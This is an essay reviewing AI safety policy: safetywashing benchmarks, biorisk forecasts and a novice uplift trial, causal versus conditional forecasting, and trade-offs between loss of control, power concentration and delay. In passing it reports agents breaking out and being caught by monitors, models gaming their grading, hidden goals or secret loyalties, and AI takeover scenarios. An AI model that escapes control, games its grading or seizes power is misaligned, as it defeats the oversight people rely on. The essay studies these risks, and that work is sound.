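The best reply is that leaders often release systems despite problems they can see. One reader recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will go ahead anyway, solving a visible problem removes a danger without hastening the release. Dai answered that the argument still applies to any problem that does delay a release. That is logically sound, but there may be only a few such problems.

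Anthropic's pause in the summer of 2026 is consistent with both sides' arguments. The company resumed most of the training once it had a monitor, much as Dai would predict. But the break-ins that prompted the pause were dangerous in themselves, and delaying the monitor would have given researchers little extra time to work on hidden problems. Dai's advice is more convincing for problems that embarrass a company without endangering many people, such as a chatbot's offensive remarks.

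Other readers objected that problems become visible gradually, and that working on a problem can help leaders notice it. Some problems also become obvious as AI improves, as reward hacking has. Dai is less hopeful that leaders will recognise the philosophical problems in time.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that a safety measure can be dangerous because it works. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. With the chalk she may die, and without it she breaks a few bones. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

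1. A safety failure that kills at least 10,000 people is certain to happen eventually.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues respond to the objection that safety might improve fast enough to prevent the failure altogether. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires a precision that destruction doesn't.

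An invented example shows how much the argument depends on its first premise. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of failing each year until its first failure, and the damage a failure would cause doubles every year. A safety measure cuts the annual chance to 5%. If the danger lasts ten years, because people then learn to build AI reliably or stop building it, the measure reduces the expected damage by about a quarter. If it lasts fifteen years, the measure makes no difference, and if it lasts twenty, the measure increases the expected damage by almost a third. The argument therefore works only if the danger lasts a long time and the possible damage keeps growing throughout. If the damage started at 10,000 deaths, it would reach the world's population in about twenty years and could grow no further.

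The example also counts only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack bigger but still saves 2,000 lives. They accept this but reply that, with AI, nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, because a small early disaster might lead people to prevent them.

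Their most important concession is that providing handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea, because the climber could grab them to slow a fall, even though they would also help her go higher. Many real safety measures resemble handles. A monitor that catches escaped agents, or a reliable way to shut down a data centre, limits the damage from an escape as well as helping to prevent one. Training that only makes a model more pleasant to use is closer to chalk, which helps her climb but doesn't slow a fall. The argument is a good reason to ask what each measure would do after a failure, but not to oppose safety measures in general.

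### Safety benchmarks and general capability

False reassurance is easier to study, because companies publish their models' scores on safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether these tests measure anything distinct from general ability. The researchers combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark's ranking of the models and the ranking by capability, where 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

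| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
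| Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company can raise its score on those benchmarks by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing". More capable models did worse on the benchmarks with strongly negative correlations.

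The study shows how false reassurance could arise, but it doesn't show that safety research made the models more capable. If a property improves whenever models become more capable, research on it may simply be unnecessary. The study also left out areas without established benchmarks, including research on making models' inner workings transparent.

Later safety tests are harder to dismiss as mere measures of capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examines how readily models acting as agents make harmful choices, found a correlation of only about 10% between a model's general quality and its safety. But these tests agree poorly with one another. The median correlation between the agent-safety benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) was 22%, too low to suggest that they measure a single quality of "safety". *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight benchmarks,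 given to 134 models, measured three distinct abilities.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same label ranked models less consistently than capability tests did. The tests may still be good, since safety may have many parts. But a company that reports one good safety score has told the public little about how its model would do on another safety test.

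### What evidence would settle the matter

Much of the useful evidence is probably in the companies' records. Notes from release decisions would test Dai's argument directly, since they could show which safety problems delayed a model, how soon the company released it after fixing them, and what other problems it knew about at the time. Google's records could show whether it was planning to release a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. To estimate the commercial value of RLHF, researchers could train copies of an old model with and without RLHF and see which one people would pay for, although they couldn't recreate the public's surprise in 2022.

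We could use incident reports to test the argument about the climber. If systems with a certain safeguard fail less often than equally capable systems without it, and their failures are no worse, the safeguard does more than the climber's chalk. This comparison will be more informative for small failures than for catastrophes, because it needs many cases and we hope catastrophes will be rare.

An overall verdict also requires converting lost time into risk. If each month of lost preparation raises existential risk by 0.2 percentage points, a four-week speed-up raises it by about 0.18 percentage points. Even if RLHF caused all of that speed-up, it reduced risk on balance if the research it made possible lowers risk by more than that. Nobody has measured either effect, and estimating the benefit of the research requires a forecast of how well future safeguards will work.

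## How well experts can forecast the effect of a safeguard

A forecaster can try to predict how fast AI will improve, how likely a catastrophe is, or what a safeguard would change. People choosing between safeguards need the last kind of forecast, which is the least studied and the hardest to check. Anyone can compare a forecast of AI progress with the models that come out, while a forecast of extinction by 2100 takes decades to check. A forecast of a safeguard's effect is harder still to check because it compares the future with the safeguard to the future without it, and only one of them will happen.

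### Biological risk with and without safeguards

The largest attempt so far to forecast the effect of safeguards concerns epidemics. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

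Everyone estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated it again on the assumption that AI had reached one of thirteen levels of ability, and again on the assumption that certain safeguards were in place. FRI gives the experts' medians in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

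| Assumption | Median risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard is for AI companies to keep their best models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules). The other is a law in the major economies requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Based on these medians, the two safeguards together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds. The 0.85 figure is approximate because the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the next. An epidemic of this size would fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

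A simple model gives similar results. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert judgement and reference classes. It supposes that AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which means about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Eleven experts and superforecasters who reviewed the model gave similar medians. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the model also relies on expert judgement and so isn't an independent check.

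Most participants in the FRI study didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their expertise.

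The condition for the 1.5% forecast had therefore been met, but experts' estimates of the risk apparently didn't rise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later put nearly the same question to 77 forecasters, and the median was still 0.3%. These were different people, but their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised their estimates. Perhaps they hadn't heard about the test, or perhaps passing it seemed less alarming once a model had done so. Either way, the 1.5% was a poor guide to what forecasters would think after that.

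The forecasters in the later survey also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. A quarter of them put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth two hundred times as much at the higher figure as at the lower one.

### A trial of what AI adds

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory. Participants received equipment and materials but no instructions, and had to work out how to do tasks that model the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

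A randomized trial gave 77 people access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Another 76 people had access to the internet without AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant.

AI may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On growing human cells, the one core task that most people managed, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, which they added afterwards, suggests that AI made success on a typical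 task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

AI helps novices much more with tasks that aren't hands-on. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on written and computer-based biology tasks as novices without it. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences. Models have improved a lot since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

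### Why neither study measures a safeguard

The survey collected opinions about a hypothetical situation. The trial measured the effect of AI without safety filters, compared with no AI. That effect is roughly the most that filters could have prevented in this group, since a perfect filter would at most have left people as they would have been without AI. In this trial, even a perfect filter would have made almost no difference to how many people finished.

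To measure the effect of an actual filter, the researchers would have needed a third group that used the same models with the filters on. Some people in that group might have found a way around the filters, and others might have given up on AI and done worse than the internet group.

Even that result would cover only one step on the way to an epidemic, and a real attacker could switch to an open model without a filter. Filters may matter more against people with some training, who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Filters may also deter people who would otherwise have attempted an attack, but no trial with volunteers can show that.

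### How well forecasters predicted the trial

The trial allowed a rare test of whether people can forecast the effect of a cause. Before they knew the results, Parry and colleagues' 77 forecasters predicted how many people in each group would finish the core tasks.

| Median prediction | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
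| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists were furthest off. The ranking is less clear for the effect of AI, which is the difference in success between the groups with and without it. The virologists expected AI to multiply success by the smallest factor, and their estimate was the closest to the result. The samples are too small for any of the differences between groups of forecasters to be reliable.

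The forecasters overrated the novices. A 27% success rate would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, and there were four. They also expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, far more than the trial found. The trial doesn't rule out the ratio they predicted, however, because its results are compatible with a success rate in the AI group anywhere from a quarter of the other group's to 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters of social science experiments also tend to overestimate effects. If forecasters do the same with safeguards, the predicted drop from 1.25% to 0.4% is probably too large.

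Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, nine raised it and 30 did not change it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory skill roughly doubled it. This suggests that they saw lack of skill as only one of several barriers.

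Their estimates also moved closer together. The forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may simply have moved their estimates towards everyone else's.

### The tournament of 2022

Debate alone had not brought people closer together in an earlier FRI project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and paid participants for persuading one another. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

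Participants have offered several explanations. They argued in written threads, and one participant waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the details by the time they came. Another suspected that the two camps had started to behave like rival teams. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

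The format of FRI's question may also have affected the answers. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") than in percentages. People who are used to probabilities are probably less swayed by the format, but nobody had tested this in FRI's participants.

FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Both groups also expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper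 by 2024 than it was, so they hadn't simply been pessimistic about technology.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual did no better than predicting no change or extending the current trend, but the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than most individuals were.

FRI found no clear relationship between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. We therefore can't use the record so far to choose between the 6% and 1% estimates, let alone to determine who is better at judging safeguards.

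### The panel of 2025 and 2026

FRI now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as having more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. AI is still progressing faster than the panel expects. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

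Other forecasters did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In 2025 Todd, who sits on the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted a lower score, but the score in September 2026 was 94%.

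Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasters were also fairly close on most other tests, but they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

Mistakes in forecasting AI progress lead to mistakes in judging safeguards. If a screening law takes four years to write and enforce, someone who expects AI to gain the dangerous ability after 2030 would think the law will be ready in time, but it will be late if AI gained that ability in 2025.

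The panel has also estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert puts this at 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. According to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts also expect US life expectancy to reach 85 by 2100 if progress is slow, and 95 if it is rapid.

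The experts' answers average over every reason progress might be slow, whether governments restrain it, the technology turns out to be difficult, or a war destroys the chip factories. These cases would have very different effects on risk and on health. The answers therefore don't show that a deliberate slowdown would lower the risk by eight percentage points, as a campaigner for one might conclude, or that it would take ten years off every American's life, as an opponent might.

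### "If the law passes" and "because the law passes"

The panel's figures are conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an outcome is if a certain event happens. A causal forecast estimates how much difference the event makes to the outcome. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains the distinction with an election. In 2025, the American economy may be more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, merely because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues. This wouldn't show that voting for Democrats harms the economy.

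The same thing can happen with a safety law. Suppose that AI has a 20% chance of being hard to control and an 80% chance of being easy to control, and that nobody can tell which. The law halves the risk of catastrophe in both cases, from 20% to 10% if AI is hard to control and from 2% to 1% if it is easy. But legislators will pass it only after a frightening accident, and accidents happen in 80% of the futures where AI is hard to control and 10% of those where it is easy. Out of 1,000 possible futures:

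| AI is | Accident, so the law passes? | Futures | Risk | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to control | Yes | 160 | 10% | 16 |
| Hard to control | No | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Easy to control | Yes | 80 | 1% | 0.8 |
| Easy to control | No | 720 | 2% | 14.4 |

Catastrophe occurs in 16.8 of the 240 futures where the law passes (7%) and in 22.4 of the 760 where it doesn't (about 3%). A perfectly accurate forecaster will therefore say that the risk is 7% if the law passes and 3% if it doesn't. A legislator who takes the difference to be the law's effect will vote against the law.

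Yet the law helps in every one of these futures. There would be 28 catastrophes if it passed in all 1,000 and 56 if it passed in none. The forecast risk is higher when the law passes because its passage is a sign that AI is hard to control.

The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. If only careful governments adopt a screening rule, countries with the rule will be safer partly because their governments are careful. The study of biological risk could be wrong in either direction. An expert who imagined governments requiring screening after an attack would give a higher risk than one who imagined an alert government requiring it in advance. We can't tell from the 0.4% figure which of these the experts had in mind.

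Betting markets have the same problem. Futarchy is a proposal to choose policies by comparing two markets, one on what happens if a policy is adopted and another on what happens if it isn't. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that such prices reveal correlation, not causation. It considers Tesla's board comparing bets on the share price if it fires Elon Musk with bets on the price if it keeps him. The board might fire Musk only if the company were in trouble, so traders would expect a lower price if he were fired, even if firing him didn't lower it.

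*Prediction Markets are Confounded* constructs a case in which a society that follows these markets makes the wrong choice. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that even fully rational traders would rate a helpful policy lower if its adoption were a sign of weakness. In the example of the safety law, such traders would be right to bet on 7%.

### How to ask about causes

The most reliable way to fix this is to decide by coin toss whether the law passes. The law would then pass in half of the dangerous futures and half of the safe ones, so its passage would no longer indicate which kind of future we are in. The conditional forecasts would be 2.8% with the law and 5.6% without it, which would reflect its true effect.

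Governments often introduce a rule in stages. Legislatures won't decide whole laws at random, but governments could randomly choose who has to comply first. This works for rules that apply to many companies, such as sellers of synthetic DNA. There are too few frontier AI companies for randomizing among them to show much about a rule's effect.

When a law can't be assigned at random, forecasters can answer a more careful question. They can estimate the risk with and without the law, given that an accident has already happened. In the example, the answers would be 7% with the law and 14% without it, so the law halves the risk. But legislators in the example always pass the law after an accident, so nobody could check the 14%. Forecasters can also compare the risk if a bill passes by one vote with the risk if it fails by one vote, since the world is probably much the same in both cases. Votes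 that close are rare, so this question would help forecasters think clearly more often than it would produce forecasts that anyone could score.

Precise wording matters for simpler questions too. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, pointed out that one question on the expert panel had asked people to predict the panel's later judgement about AI progress. FRI had reported the answers as probabilities of the progress itself, and it corrected the report.

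AI may make careful questions easier to answer. Alexander suggests building a causal forecast from many conditional forecasts, each assuming a different combination of background facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. On ordinary questions, AI forecasters are now about as good as skilled people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the margin was too small to be significant.

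It is less clear how good AI is at the harder kind of question. FRI found about a year ago that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. FRI is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see what the change caused. Even with more computing, the method of combinations can hold fixed only the facts that someone has thought of and can state. In the example, nobody knows the decisive fact, which is how hard AI is to control.

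### Questions that events could answer by the end of 2028

Forecasters could begin with a repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial. The 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing its results gave a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated it with 2026 models. A new trial could add the missing third group, which would use AI with the safety filters on, and forecasters could predict how far the filters would reduce success. The new trial would need to be larger than the first. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, or about 200 if they used the cell-growing task and the gap was as wide as in 2025.

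DNA screening would be a better way to test forecasts of a law's effect. A government could randomly choose which suppliers must screen their orders in the first year, then send disguised test orders to all of them. Forecasters would predict what share of the test orders each group would fill. This wouldn't measure how many epidemics the rule prevents, but a rule that stops few test orders is unlikely to prevent many epidemics.

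AI companies could get answers even sooner. In a sealed test environment, a company could switch on its monitor for a random half of its agents' tasks and count how many agents break the rules in each half. Outside forecasters would predict the difference before the test begins. They could have their scores within weeks, and the company could repeat the test with every new model and monitor. After a few dozen rounds, we could tell whether anyone is good at predicting a monitor's effect.

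## Which disagreements change the choice of policy

A disagreement matters to the choice of policy only if settling it would lead someone to choose differently. Some people disagree tenfold about the size of a risk but support the same law. Others may agree that a law would lower one risk and raise another but weigh those effects differently, so good forecasts of what each safeguard does would not end the argument over which ones to adopt.

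The most famous disagreement is about the overall probability of catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks), through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano), to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). This disagreement matters more for some policies than for others.

### Loss of control against power concentration

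Limiting frontier AI to a few companies makes coordination and supervision easier, but it also concentrates power. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discussed this trade-off in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. She pointed out that power may concentrate even without such a policy, because the best models cost so much to train.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, thinks the choice of policy depends on the relative size of the two dangers. The informed estimates he gave for the chance of a catastrophic loss of control range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, which is wide enough to reverse that choice.

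Suppose a measure, such as licensing only two companies to build frontier AI, would cut the risk of losing control by a fifth. Suppose it would also add one percentage point to the risk that a few people seize power, with equally bad results. If L is the chance of losing control without the measure, the measure lowers the total risk only if

L ÷ 5 > 1%, which means L > 5%.

| Chance of losing control | Risk removed (points) | Risk added (points) | Change in total risk (points) |
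|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 1 | +0.98 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | −9 |

At 50%, the measure removes ten times as much risk as it adds, while at 0.1% it adds fifty times as much as it removes. People whose estimates are much closer can still reach opposite conclusions. Someone who says 2% and someone who says 20% may both think AI is among the gravest dangers in the world, but the first should oppose this measure and the second should support it.

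The threshold also depends on the other two numbers. If the measure cuts the risk of losing control by only a tenth and adds two points of the other risk, the threshold rises to 20%. If it cuts the risk by two fifths and adds half a point, the threshold falls to 1.25%. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 50% should support all three versions, and someone who puts it at 0.1% should support none. For someone at 10%, the answer depends on how well licensing works and how easily it could be abused, so they would probably learn more by studying those questions than by refining their estimate.

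Toner complains that two camps rarely engage with each other. One argues that everyone will die unless power is concentrated, and the other that nobody will die and power should be spread as widely as possible. She thinks the risks of extinction and of concentrated power could both be high, and that anyone who wants to concentrate control of AI should also plan how to disperse it afterwards.

The disagreement over L matters much less for a measure that lowers one risk without raising the other. Toner's candidates include more disclosure by AI companies, technical expertise in government, and research into how AI systems work. Wiblin adds methods for detecting hidden goals in a model. These methods might reveal both a goal that arose by accident in training and a secret loyalty that someone inserted to seize power. People at 0.1% and at 50% could both support them, though they might disagree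 about how much to spend. Wiblin admits that measures of this kind are hard to find.

### Which takeover would be worse

The 5% threshold applies only if a seizure of power by people would be as bad as a loss of control to AI. The threshold is 10% if the seizure would be twice as bad and 2.5% if it would be half as bad. Someone who counts only extinction as a catastrophe might give almost no weight to a dictator who keeps people alive, and would then support the measure at nearly any value of L.

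*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), a rough note by Tom Davidson, argues that people who seized power would be worse rulers than AI systems that did. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while AI companies try to reward their models for being honest and kind. But the comparison should be between the AI systems and the people that would actually seize power. An AI that seized power would be one whose training had at least partly failed. It might still have some of the values its makers intended, if they had made it kind but failed to make it accept human control. A person who seized power would probably be unusually ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI.

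Davidson leans only slightly towards this conclusion. He notes that future models may get most of their later training from automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness. That caveat looks more important now that Christiano has warned that models are learning to game their grading. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people there had earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better.

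The disagreement is partly about what each kind of ruler would do and partly about values. Two people could agree that an AI would fill the galaxy with contented minds unlike ours and that a dictator would preserve a miserable humanity, and still disagree about which is worse.

### What a year of delay costs people alive now

A slowdown postpones the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. About 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI would soon cure nearly every disease and reverse ageing, each year of delay would deprive about that share of the people now alive of the chance of a much longer life.

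Let p be the chance that AI kills everyone if it arrives now, d the amount by which a year's delay would lower that chance, and h the share of people who die in a year. Without the delay, the expected share of people who live to benefit is 1 − p. With it, the share is (1 − h)(1 − p + d). The delay therefore saves lives among people now alive if, approximately,

d > h(1 − p).

With h at 0.75% and p at 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than h(1 − p), or about 0.6 percentage points. We multiply by 1 − p because the people who die during the delay lose out only if AI would not have killed them anyway.

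*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines this trade-off from a person-affecting view, on which only people who already exist count. Bostrom argues that, on this view, building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could permanently give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

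Both figures compare launching now with never launching. That is relevant to a permanent ban like the one in Senator Sanders's bill, but most supporters of a slowdown or halt want to build superintelligence later and more safely. For them, the useful part of the paper is a formula for the best time to launch. It amounts to waiting until the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, m₁ is the same chance afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth each year. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40, or 2.5%, to match the 40 remaining years. The best time to launch is then when the risk reaches about 19%, after eight months.

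But far fewer than one person in 40 dies each year, even though people have about 40 years left on average, because most deaths come late in life. With the actual rate of 0.75% in the formula, the launch should wait until the risk has fallen to 6%, which takes more than eleven years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Still, the best delay in this example is years rather than months, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

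In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best policy is usually to go quickly until superintelligence is technically possible, then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the real system to study. He also warns that an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military during a pause, and that pausing too early could leave people unwilling to accept a later pause. The best delay would be longer if medicine were likely to improve without superintelligence. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90%.

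The chance of dying while waiting also varies greatly from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, and an 80-year-old American roughly a 5% chance. If both put the risk from AI at 20% and care only about their own survival, a year's delay benefits the younger one if it lowers that risk by 0.06 percentage points. The older one needs a reduction of about four percentage points, so the two could agree on every fact and still want different policies.

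Olle Häggström, who wants a halt, was 58 when he replied to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, old enough to gain more than most from an early launch. He nevertheless called accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*. In the comments on *Optimal Timing*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue for the person-affecting view as the correct stance, or as the one he would endorse all things considered. He had planned to add an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but, according to the note that opens the online version, left it out to keep the paper from growing even longer.

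### Counting future generations

If future generations count as much as people alive today, the deaths during a year of delay are a tiny part of what is at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, as Bostrom assumed in earlier work, a year's delay loses about a billionth of the future. Almost any reduction in extinction risk would be worth that loss. He notes in the new paper that even very long delays can be best on this view.

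Waiting still has a cost, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have prevented. In the formula, h then becomes the yearly chance of such a catastrophe. If that chance is 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a year's delay has to remove the following share of the risk from AI to be worthwhile:

| Risk from AI without the delay | If only people alive now count | If future generations count equally |
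|---|---|---|
| 2% | 37% | 5% |
| 20% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Suppose a one-year delay for safety work removes a tenth of the risk. People who put the risk at 20% or 50% should then favour the delay whether or not they count future generations. People who put it at 2% should favour it if they count future generations and oppose it if they count only people now alive. So the disagreement about future generations matters most to people who think the risk is real but fairly low.

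Counting future generations doesn't justify waiting for perfect safety. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity should. Better safety methods might therefore lead such a developer to launch a system that humanity would do better to hold back.

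### Field's survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience in AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about one in ten replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with eight technical concepts. Each then read one of four randomly assigned passages and rated the statements again.

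The survey found that 78% of respondents (77% in the body of the paper) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43% of respondents agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, so agreeing with the first evidently commits a person to very little.

The other answers tended to fall into two groups. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people will control, while others saw it as an agent that people may fail to control. The first group was more likely to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that companies should build human-level AI soon. This difference matters for policy because, as Toner points out, an AI that remains a tool can still help a small group seize power but will not seize power itself. Someone who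 expects AI to remain a tool therefore has little reason to accept more concentrated power to keep AI under control.

Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

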